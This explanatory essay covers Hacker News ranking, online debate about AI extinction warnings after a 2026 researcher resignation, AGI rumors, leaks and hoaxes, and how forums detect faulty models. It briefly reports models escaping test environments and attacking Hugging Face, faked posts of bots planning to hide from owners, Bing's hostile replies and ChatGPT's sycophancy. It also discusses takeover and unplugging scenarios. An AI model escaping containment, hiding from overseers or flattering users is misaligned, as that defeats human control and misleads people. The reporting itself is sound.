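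Hacker News is for whatever satisfies "intellectual curiosity", according to its *Guidelines*. Most politics is off-topic, as is most of what television news would cover, unless it is evidence of an interesting new phenomenon. An AI researcher's public warning could therefore be on-topic or off-topic. Under the same guidelines, commenters should respond to the strongest plausible reading of a comment, and avoid shallow dismissals and hints that other people are paid shills.

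Readers can vote stories up but not down. Someone who thinks a story doesn't belong can flag it, and enough flags push it down the page or "kill" it, which hides it from most readers. Other users can restore a killed post by vouching for it. Users with enough karma can also downvote comments, which makes them fade.

### How stories rise and sink

The commonly cited ranking formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{points}-1)^{0.8}}{(\text{hours}+2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

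"Hours" is the time since someone submitted the story. A two-hour-old story with 40 points scores 39^0.8 divided by 4^1.8, or about 1.55. An eight-hour-old story with 200 points scores 199^0.8 divided by 10^1.8, or about 1.09, so it ranks lower despite having five times the points. It would need about 308 points to match the newer story's score. A Hacker News story's score falls as it ages, unlike a post's score under Reddit's old formula.

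Penalties can reverse the order. If the newer story received a penalty factor of 0.4, its score would drop to 0.62, below the older story's score.

The evidence for the Hacker News ranking formula is good but old. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their order with the order the site's published code would produce. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted, and the exceptions all ranked lower, which is consistent with penalties. About 20% of front-page stories carried a penalty. Shirriff's own article was penalized within minutes of reaching the front page, reportedly because software for detecting organized voting misfired.

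The FAQ still describes a formula that divides points by a power of time, but gives no exponents. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* notes that administrators can change the constants, and even the method, while the server is running.

Heated threads fall down the Hacker News rankings fastest. The published code multiplies a story's score by (points/comments)² if the story has more than 20 comments and more comments than points. Shirriff found that the live site applied this penalty only once a story had 40 comments, and suspected that it cubed the ratio instead of squaring it. A story with 60 points and 80 comments would keep 42% of its score with the cube, or 56% with the square. One article fell from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments.

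According to the FAQ, software still demotes "overheated discussions", so an argument about extinction may leave the front page because of how heated it is. In the thread *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* (edwintorok, 2014), someone who was apparently a moderator denied that the algorithm penalized stories on social issues, and said they fell mostly because of user flags and software that detects organized voting.

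### How much of the site is about AI

*When did AI take over Hacker News?*, a 2025 analysis by the programmer Zach Perkel, covered 24,910 stories that reached the daily top ten between January 2019 and August 15, 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled the stories, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* The number about AI rose from 89 in the last quarter of 2022 to 174 in the first quarter of 2023, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. At ten stories a day, AI's share of the top stories went from about 10% to 19%.

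FAUN.dev attributes the takeoff to GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. Quarterly totals can't show whether this is right, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, when most of the quarter was over.

Later counts used different methods, so their percentages don't form one series.

| Count | Stories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perkel | Daily top ten, 2019 to August 2025 | 89 AI stories in late 2022, 174 in early 2023 |
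| beekthos | Titles of all new submissions containing the word "AI" | 10.9% in 2025, 14.4% in 2026 up to August |
| lcamtuf | Daily top five, February 2026 | At least one AI story on 25 of 28 days |

beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, found that the share first passed 1% in October 2016, 5% in February 2023 and 10% in May 2025. It peaked at 15.9% in February 2026, the month that lcamtuf (2026), in *How much of HN is AI?*, happened to sample. The word "AI" alone misses many stories, including any that name only a company. With those names and terms such as "LLM" added, the 2026 share is 21.9%.

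Neither these counts nor Perkel's labels for tone separate extinction from programming tools as topics. Over the whole period, 52% of AI stories were positive, but in the unfinished third quarter of 2025 the negative share reached 42%, the highest since ChatGPT's release. In the Hacker News thread about the analysis, several users objected that Perkel's example of a negative article only asked readers to question whether an AI future was inevitable.

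A high share of negative posts isn't unusual on Hacker News. Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* found that negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. Extinction warnings are also negative, so if readers do reward negativity, they reward the warnings as well as attacks on them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years working on AI, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives admit more fear in private than to the press. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*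 notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Earlier resignations with similar warnings had spread much less, and Lichtenberg (2026) set out to explain the difference in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Timing is one plausible reason. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) linked the resignation to that summer's incidents, in which models had broken out of test environments.

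Several Hacker News threads followed. WorldPing's *Gambling with our lives* includes an early snapshot of one, with 41 points and 31 comments. In 2013, Hacker News penalized stories with more comments than points once they reached 40 comments.

In another thread, about the BBC's report, one commenter asked whether the BBC would also publish the views of an Anthropic employee who put the risk at 0%. Another replied that the warning was in line with the median AI researcher's estimate in a 2022 survey. That was roughly right, but the survey's median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the question had no deadline. Hubinger's estimate was higher and covered only ten years.

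Much of the thread went off topic. One user didn't see why this was news, since so much science fiction had told the same story, and that comment set off a long exchange about *Star Trek*. One fan had found most of the show's technology plausible except the talking computer, which chatbots have since surpassed. Another user asked whether the fan had found faster-than-light travel plausible too.

### Warnings as marketing

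Many commenters treated the resignation as publicity. One said that the "PR plays" were getting old and that the companies should explain why their models hadn't delivered the business benefits they had promised. There is a serious argument behind this suspicion. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which impresses customers and investors. Fear may also lead to regulation that large companies can afford to comply with and small ones can't. Huamani (2026) reported the same suspicion outside Hacker News.

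Employees who hold shares also have a financial motive. When another Anthropic safety researcher resigned in February, a commenter under *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Warns of World in Peril in Resignation* (jacquesm, 2026) said the resignation had nothing to do with safety. The commenter wrote that Anthropic had just raised $20 billion and that the researcher could sell shares and leave to write poetry.

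That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A commenter in the BBC thread made the same point, and asked skeptics what warning they would believe and how a researcher should give one. Nobody gave a good answer in the visible replies.

Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's exit. But his agreement would be strange advertising, since he also acknowledged that there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. It was also risky for business, as Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to SiliconANGLE.

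SiliconANGLE also quoted the investor Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, it should list the risk in the filing for its stock market debut. Leaving it out would strongly suggest that Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings, but including it would prove little, because companies list remote dangers in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The theory that the warnings are marketing is weakest for incidents that an outsider reported, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and stronger for figures like "more than 10%", which nobody outside the company can check. Even if Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, they may be wrong. People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, so employees agree partly because of who applied.

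### Tools that disappoint at work

Engineers use AI for hours a day and see it fail, which makes it hard to fear that it will take over. In a thread about the gap between AI's promoters and everyone else, one user described asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, about *nhảy sạp*, a Vietnamese dance. It produced a plausible summary but attached a video about the business software SAP. Another user got a false diagnosis from Gemini that a musical instrument was broken, and the maker confirmed that it was working normally. In May 2026, a post titled "I believe there are entire companies right now under AI psychosis" was the day's most-upvoted story on Hacker News, with 1,404 points.

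The failures are real, but experiences in the same thread varied. The instrument's owner had also asked Gemini about an obscure idea in tango music, and it found the one Spanish video that explained it. Two people with access to the same Microsoft assistant reported opposite results. A user who said that AI got 85% of answers wrong also said they rarely tried it.

Average reliability is a poor guide to danger when an agent can fail many times with little consequence. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into one computer on each attempt. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. An engineer who watched only one attempt would almost certainly see it fail. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a defender may notice them. The same reasoning applies to mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of wrong proofs and keep the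 right one.

This argument has become weaker since 2023. The benchmark scores and task lengths that Todd tracked rose faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to escape their test environment. A company can still waste a lot of money on AI that its staff find useless, but that is better evidence about the company's managers than about what the strongest models can do when people let them run for days.

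### The missing mechanism

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that people who warn about superintelligence skip the most important step, which is explaining how anyone would build it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complains that Yudkowsky described at length what superintelligent machines would do to people without giving that explanation. The same objection would apply to a bioethics conference talk about fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. After Coxon's resignation, Newport said flatly that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence.

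On Hacker News the objection more often concerns the difficulty of building physical things. On the day of Coxon's warning, a user called areoform blamed it on "industrial illiteracy" and asked readers whether they had tried making a lightbulb. Software developers can fail a thousand times and lose almost nothing, but each attempt at building a pressure vessel or a bioweapon takes materials and time and may kill the person making it.

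areoform took biology as the test case. AI companies had reported that their models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, largely on the strength of multiple-choice questions. But a randomized trial in a real laboratory found no significant improvement on the core tasks, and experts had predicted more. The laboratory work is also hard to reproduce. When 88 laboratories measured the glow of the same engineered bacteria, their results typically varied by a factor of about 1.5, which counts as precise in biology. An AI trying to improve a design would struggle to tell a better one from an ordinary wobble in the measurements.

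areoform's comment is the best skeptical one in the September threads, and areoform concedes that the worst case could happen after years of investment in standardized, automated laboratories. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what models could do by the time areoform wrote. A catastrophe also needn't involve biology. One reply asked about attacks on critical infrastructure like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and added that destroying things is much easier than creating them.

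In the BBC thread, one user asked how events would unfold and why people couldn't simply unplug an AI that lives in data centers. Others replied that people already run models on laptops, that an AI with a credit card could hire humans, and that shutting down every data center would itself leave many people hungry. One compared the problem to playing against the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. Another objected that a player can also smash the computer.

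The Stockfish comparison is circular because it presupposes that the real world is a game with fixed rules in which the AI is already far stronger. The question "How will you know when to unplug the power?" is harder to dismiss. In July, Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent had attacked it, so it could not have said which machine to switch off. However, OpenAI paused training once it understood what had happened, and nothing prevented it from doing so.

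In the most detailed nuclear scenario in the thread, an agent would have to find the launch codes, fake the president's voice and get into military communications, and soldiers would still have to obey. Its author concluded that smaller disasters were more plausible.

Newport's demand for a route to superintelligence has a partial answer. The usual proposal, from Good, is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in April that Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input. One experiment is far from a machine that redesigns itself without help, but companies now report taking the first step on this route. People who flatly say that companies can't go further should explain why.

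### Harms that have already arrived

Some engineers accept that AI is dangerous but think extinction is the wrong danger to discuss, because legislators have limited time and any they spend on superintelligence is taken from layoffs, energy bills and the use of people's work without permission. Many members of artist-led anti-AI communities agree. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that companies can do damage in pursuit of something they will never build. He rejects Coxon's prediction but shares the anger at the companies.

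Present harms are disputed too. When one engineer blamed AI for the scarcity of junior programming jobs, another cited data showing that software job openings had been roughly flat for two or three years. A third replied that they were flat at about 60% of the pre-pandemic level. Others blamed over-hiring during the pandemic, or thought executives were using AI as an excuse. Anyone who demands a proven mechanism for extinction should also demand one for the claim that AI is causing the shortage of junior jobs.

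The two concerns also overlap more than the argument implies. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company, and people who fear extinction expect more incidents like it. A rule requiring developers to contain their models during tests would address both concerns. Fortune (2026) made a related criticism of Coxon, that his warning didn't say what anybody should do next, though a user in the BBC thread suggested joining PauseAI.

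### Believers, and whether opinion has moved

Users who believe the warnings are easy to find on the site. One participant in the BBC thread was certain that something would eventually dominate humanity, and thought that once phones and laptops could run capable models, no one could regain control of an escaped AI. Another compared AI companies to a nuclear weapons industry that maximizes profit. A third thought regulatory capture was a real danger but was sad that it gave people a reason not to think about the risk from AI.

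Nobody knows which side is larger. Hacker News hides the points on other people's comments, so a reader can see which comments rank near the top but not how many points they have. Users disagree about which way the votes lean. In the thread about Perkel's analysis, one said that criticism of AI gets downvotes, and another said that praise does. A third, who had written quite a few comments against AI, said that all of them had more upvotes than downvotes. The moderator dang attributes such contradictions to people generalizing from a few comments they dislike, sometimes just one, and says the impression rarely fades.

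Story points give a rough idea of what holds readers' attention. In March, usefulposter linked to the site's rule against AI-written comments, and within about a day the thread had 1,582 comments and 4,102 points. July's thread on OpenAI's admission got just over a quarter as many points in a day. Far more readers turned out to protect their own conversations from AI than to discuss a model's escape, although it is easier to vote for a rule than to decide what to make of an attack.

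The skeptics' argument has changed, though nobody has measured whether the ratio of skeptics to believers has. Before 2023 a skeptic could say that AI systems would never work well. In the 2025 thread, one user linked to the site's discussion of AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current AI boom. Another user noted how many commenters there had doubted neural networks. By September 2026, the user areoform treated AI's mathematical proofs as common ground and argued only about whether the same method would work outside software.

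The accusation that AI extinction warnings are marketing has barely changed. In February, skeptics pointed to a researcher's shares. In June, users commenting on *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (swolpers, 2026) disputed whether Anthropic's caution in releasing its models was real. In September, some called it publicity when a researcher gave up his shares. The February and September skeptics may not have been the same people. Hacker News accounts are public and the guidelines discourage users from routinely creating new ones, so following a few hundred accounts from 2022 to 2026 would show whether individual engineers changed their minds or different engineers started commenting.

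## How rumors, leaks and vague hints spread

Vagueposting means hinting at secret knowledge, such as an unreleased model, without saying anything others can check. AI company employees do it, and so do anonymous accounts that seem to know them. A typical rumor starts with such a hint on X. Someone posts a screenshot on Reddit, commenters guess what it means, journalists report the excitement, and the company denies the story. A vague enough hint can't turn out false. If someone writes that next month will be wild, readers can take any AI company's release that month as confirmation.

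People also use "vagueposting" as an accusation. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the tech journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", according to Fortune. Lorenz wanted specific instances of negligence, so that somebody could correct them. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, agreed that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. The charge is partly fair, because readers can't check what Coxon wrote about executives' private fears, but he signed his name and stated his main claim plainly.

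### "AGI has been achieved internally"

On September 18, 2023, an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted "AGI has been achieved internally." The post named no company and gave no evidence, but readers assumed it was about OpenAI. Most didn't believe it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. Some gave it a small chance of being true, because the account had predicted GPT-4's release date and mentioned Gobi, an unreleased OpenAI model, months before the news site The Information did.

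The account was then deactivated, and members of r/singularity started a thread about its disappearance. On September 26, Sam Altman replied there with the same five words. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, according to *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023). OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT would be able to see, hear and speak, so people were already watching the company closely.

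Altman soon edited the comment to say he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment." An OpenAI researcher, Will Depue, continued the joke with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips. He was alluding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make paperclips.

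The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* explained AGI, the forum and the paperclips, because newspaper readers, unlike members of r/singularity, couldn't be expected to understand the joke otherwise. Cheung's newsletter reported the comment the next day under a headline about Altman teasing AGI, and mentioned his edit in parentheses.

He had added no evidence to the original claim, but people reacted with annoyance, worry or delight because the head of the company had repeated it. The Algorithmic Bridge concluded from this that outsiders will probably have no way to check whether a company has built AGI, so forecasters should predict when somebody influential will first claim it with strong evidence. The essay predicted that this person would be Altman. But according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Jensen Huang, the head of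 the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived.

Traders on a play-money prediction site also bet on the rumor. The question was *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025* that a major lab believed it had AGI before October 2023, and at one point they put the chance at 10%. One participant posted a screenshot of a screenshot because the original tweet was gone. Another bet on "yes" partly because some people already counted GPT as AGI, so the bet could have won even if Jimmy Apples had no inside information.

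### Why a lucky guesser looks like an insider

Two days after Altman's comment, a LessWrong user called Jorterder tried to find out whether Jimmy Apples had inside knowledge. In *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, Jorterder (2023) asked for volunteers and argued that if the account's earlier predictions had come true, the new claim was worth investigating even as a rumor. In a second post the same day, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, Jorterder (2023) linked to a report and concluded that the account was "a credible insider". Readers voted the posts down to −4 and −6.

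A good record is normally a reason to trust someone. The trouble is that people notice an anonymous account only after it has been right several times. Suppose 1,000 accounts each predict eight yes-or-no events by tossing a coin. The expected number with a perfect record is

$$1000 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \frac{1000}{256} \approx 3.9$$

If 1,000 accounts each guess the outcomes of eight events with 50% odds, about four will get all eight right, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Those four can truthfully point to a perfect record, and hardly anyone remembers the other 996, but each of the four still has only a 50% chance of getting the next prediction right.

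An account can appear to predict well without being lucky if it deletes its wrong guesses. If it makes 16 random yes-or-no guesses, about eight will be right, and deleting the others leaves eight correct predictions and no visible mistakes. A commenter called Person suspected Jimmy Apples of something like this, writing that a common trick among sports fans on Twitter could explain some of the predictions. In the usual version, a fan posts many possible results before a match and deletes the wrong ones afterward.

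Person added that the evidence for the other predictions was shaky because the account deleted its posts every few months and its supporters had to rely on other people's copies. Person also refused to count as correct the prediction that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The only other commenter, bohaska, asked how anybody could verify Jorterder's claim.

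A perfect prediction record is weak evidence that an account belongs to an insider when readers can't see deleted posts. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 accounts each make eight yes-or-no predictions. Five belong to real insiders, who are right 95% of the time, and the rest guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. On average, about 3.3 insiders and 3.9 guessers will get all eight right, so a perfect record raises the chance that an account belongs to an insider from 0.5% to 46%. But if 100 of the guessers make extra predictions and delete their mistakes until only eight correct ones remain, the chance falls to about 3%.

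Some of Jimmy Apples' predictions would have been hard to get right by chance. Nobody would guess the name "Gobi", so if the account really posted it months early, it probably had a source. But a person can learn a code name from a friend or a contractor without knowing what the model can do. Jorterder moved too quickly from a record on names and dates to a claim about AGI, which even people inside OpenAI might have disagreed about.

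### The rumors of January 2025

The next big AGI rumor came from several sources. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it was testing o3, a model trained to reason through problems. In January Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Other staff posted teasers, and some fans took them as a sign that OpenAI had already built AGI.

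Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that a post by the writer Gwern Branwen had added to the excitement. Branwen suggested that the new models could produce training data for still better ones, and that this might explain why OpenAI's staff sounded almost euphoric. Branwen also speculated that the company might have passed the point at which its models could take over AI research. Branwen later said that the people who had seemed euphoric included Altman, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown and Jimmy Apples, but not several other anonymous accounts.

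Brown tried to calm people down on January 17. He complained of "lots of vague AI hype" on social media and wrote that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence and that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. On January 20 Altman wrote that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". The Decoder (2025) noted that Brown's caution clashed with what other OpenAI researchers were saying that month.

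Altman's denial deserves some weight even though he runs the company, because a false denial would have misled investors and many employees could have exposed it. He also had a reason to lower expectations, since people who expect AGI will be disappointed by an ordinary new model. If he was telling the truth, Jimmy Apples was wrong in 2023, unless the account and Altman meant different things by AGI.

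The rumor also grew because readers dropped Altman's qualifications and treated knowing how to build something as having built it. Later that year, readers also dropped the qualifications in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". Shivam notes that the essay described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code without help. Altman's podcast remark about the singularity in July 2026 had no such qualification, and it spread much further.

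### Leaks and hoaxes of 2026

Some leaks are real. On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released. The company had accidentally left a draft blog post naming the model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change" in performance. The same store contained details of a private event for chief executives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Five days after Fortune's report, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

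Readers could tell on the first day that the Mythos leak was better sourced than the Jimmy Apples rumor. Reporters had read the documents and knew where they came from, and Anthropic confirmed the story, so nobody had to rely on an anonymous person's track record. Still, the leak proved only that the model existed, not that it was as good as the draft claimed, because the draft was promotional writing.

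A hoax the month before had looked more like an accident than the real leak did. As the Super Bowl ended, people shared screenshots of a Reddit thread by someone who claimed to work for OpenAI. The poster was upset that the company had not run an advertisement they had worked on, and seemed to reveal the whole video by mistake. The video showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård with a shiny orb and wraparound earbuds, apparently OpenAI's first hardware device, The Verge reported.

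ZDNET's *Did an OpenAI employee just fumble the big hardware surprise of 2026?* treated the story as plausible. It described how data hidden in an image file led to a server holding the full video, and explained why OpenAI had supposedly withdrawn the advertisement. People who follow such a trail may feel they have uncovered a secret themselves, but a hoaxer can plant the trail.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the story "fake news". Its marketing chief, Kate Rouch, also denied a supposed article in the trade magazine Ad Age, one of several invented headlines in circulation, according to Fortune (2026). A marketing agency had also offered to pay for posts about a Super Bowl campaign with OpenAI. The company's denial was accurate, but Skarsgård's representatives later said that he really had appeared in the video, so it was not a deepfake, and people who had noticed that the footage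 looked real were right.

Another hoax that winter concerned AI risk directly. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents were supposed to talk to each other, opened at the end of January 2026. Screenshots soon circulated in which bots seemed to predict humanity's fall by 2047 or plan to hide from their owners. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared one of the posts about hiding. According to Newsbeast's *Όλοι μιλούσαν για το τέλος το 2047*, a reporter for MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it.

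The engineer Suhail Kakar showed how easy this was by posting on the site himself, which took about 30 seconds. Harlan Stewart, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the three most viral screenshots of bots discussing private communication. Two led to people advertising messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Stewart's correction is more persuasive because his institute warns that AI could cause human extinction, which gave him more reason than most to welcome frightening evidence.

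### AI and the Erdős problems

Rumors about mathematics are easier to settle, because experts can check a proof or find an old one. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online list of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an open one, and it found a published solution unknown to Sawhney. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then found solutions to nine more in the same way, plus partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American.

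eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* follows the claim as it grew. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated this, according to The Decoder, and it sounded as if GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems.

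Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that "open" on his list means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post. Finding the existing solutions was still useful because mathematicians had lost track of them. AI later helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through similar searches.

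The same mistake happened again early on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, had met on a Discord server about AI. Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, found with GPT-5.2, and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

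This was the background to the denial that a member of r/singularity posted on December 31. The denial was reasonable, but by January 4 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Anyone who had concluded from the October and December corrections that AI couldn't solve such problems was now wrong.

Stronger results followed. The mathematician Terence Tao called a solution to Erdős problem 281 that month "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended accepting the paper if a person had submitted it to one of the field's top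 journals. OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems in August.

Tao also warned that successes go viral while failures rarely get published. In a database of AI attempts, the success rate was 1–2%. If 1,000 hobbyists each try a problem at that rate, 10 to 20 will succeed, and forum users will hear mostly from them. As with the lucky guessers, the missing failures make AI look more reliable than it is, but a correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed.

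One remedy is to choose the problems before anyone tries them. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 difficult problems that were open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Success on a fixed list was therefore still uncommon in September.

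### How corrections travel on Reddit

No study has followed corrections of AI rumors. The closest evidence is about political news. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) collected news posts from 2016 to 2018 that had a reply linking to a fact-checking site. They used the site's verdict to class each post as true, false or mixed, then added other posts that linked to the same stories, for a total of about 29,000 conversations.

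The median false post received its first fact-check after 64 minutes, and the median true post after 117 minutes. Comments on false posts came at an increasing rate until the fact-check appeared, then declined faster than comments on true posts. Fact-checked false posts averaged 582 comments, and fact-checked true posts averaged 930. Earlier research on Twitter, by contrast, found that false stories traveled farther and faster than true ones.

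Bond and Garrett could not show that the fact-checks caused the decline. People may be most likely to check a story when its thread is busiest, just before activity would have slowed anyway. Fact-checks may also be more common in forums whose members already welcome them.

Many copies of a story also go uncorrected. Nearly two thirds of the posts in the collection had no fact-check in the thread, though these threads were mostly small and held only about 15% of all comments. In them, false stories got about as much discussion as true ones. A member of r/singularity may therefore see a rumor corrected within the hour while readers of a smaller forum discuss it as news.

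Fact-checkers also need a claim they can test. Bond and Garrett's collection leaves out stories that nobody could verify, and a vague hint about a secret model can't be verified either. Bloom could correct Weil because he knew what "open" meant on his own list, but nobody outside OpenAI could correct Jimmy Apples in the same way.

Ordinary users hesitate to correct each other. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 150 Australian undergraduates 20 posts, half of them false, and asked whether they believed each one and would comment on it. The students tended to think posts were false, yet they were less willing to dispute those posts than to endorse posts they believed. Their disputes were correct more often than their endorsements. Vithanage and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that wrongly accusing someone of spreading a falsehood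 is embarrassing. Students reacting to prepared posts may not behave like anonymous Reddit users, but the result suggests that one specific objection under a rumor deserves more weight than several excited replies.

X has a more formal system, in which users write notes that appear beneath misleading posts. According to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), the notes reduced the spread of such posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. For example, if 10% of authors would have deleted a post without a note, about 18% would do so with one. On Reddit, by contrast, authors were less likely to delete posts that had received a fact-check, and moderators were more likely to remove them.

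Deleting a false claim stops it from spreading, but also removes the mistake from the author's visible record. Corrected authors don't seem to become more careful either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) suggests that some may dismiss a correction or take it as an attack on their reputation. Jorterder would have needed an archive made before the deletions to judge an account like Jimmy Apples fairly.

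## How user forums notice faulty models before companies do

Readers can test a complaint about a released model, unlike a rumor about a secret one. If someone on r/ChatGPT posts that the chatbot has started praising every idea, thousands of people can check for themselves. Forum users have several times spotted real faults that companies' own tests missed, but they have also complained just as confidently about models that had not changed.

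### Why a crowd can see what a test misses

A company tests a model on a limited number of conversations before releasing it. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that a test of $n$ conversations contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of 100,000 conversations. If the company tests 10,000 conversations, the chance that the fault shows up is about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the company would need to test about 300,000, and a tester would still have to recognize the fault. If users then hold 10 million conversations a day, they encounter it about 100 times a day.

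Most users affected by a fault don't post about it. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, a fault affects 100 of them, and one affected user in 1,000 posts about it. That produces one report every ten days. If a forum gets about 50 complaints a day about the model, chance alone will typically move that number by about seven from day to day, so nobody could notice the extra report. A fault would have to add perhaps 20 posts a day to stand out. At the same posting rate, it would have to affect 20,000 conversations a day, or 1 in 500, and a fault that common would have appeared about 20 times in a test of 10,000 conversations.

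Counting complaints is a poor way to find rare faults. Forum users can find one if the symptom is distinctive, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, because anyone who searches for it will find somebody else's post from ten days earlier. Nobody will connect the posts if the symptom is just a slightly worse answer.

Most of the faults in the best-documented cases were not rare. Testers missed them because they were measuring something else, or because their test conversations ran under different conditions from users' conversations.

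### From an odd reply to a fix

A complaint usually begins when a user gets one strange reply. They can't tell whether the prompt, bad luck or a change in the model caused it, so they post a screenshot and ask whether anyone else has seen the same thing. Others answer with their own examples, the complaint spreads to other forums, and journalists write about it. The company then investigates, if it hasn't already, and explains or reverses the change.

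In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine, users posted conversations in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, insulted them or declared its love. Sydney was an early code name that the model had learned in training. Newspapers reported the story, and within two weeks of the launch Microsoft limited how long each conversation could run, because the strangest replies came late in long ones.

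### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea after the update, including delusions and destructive plans.

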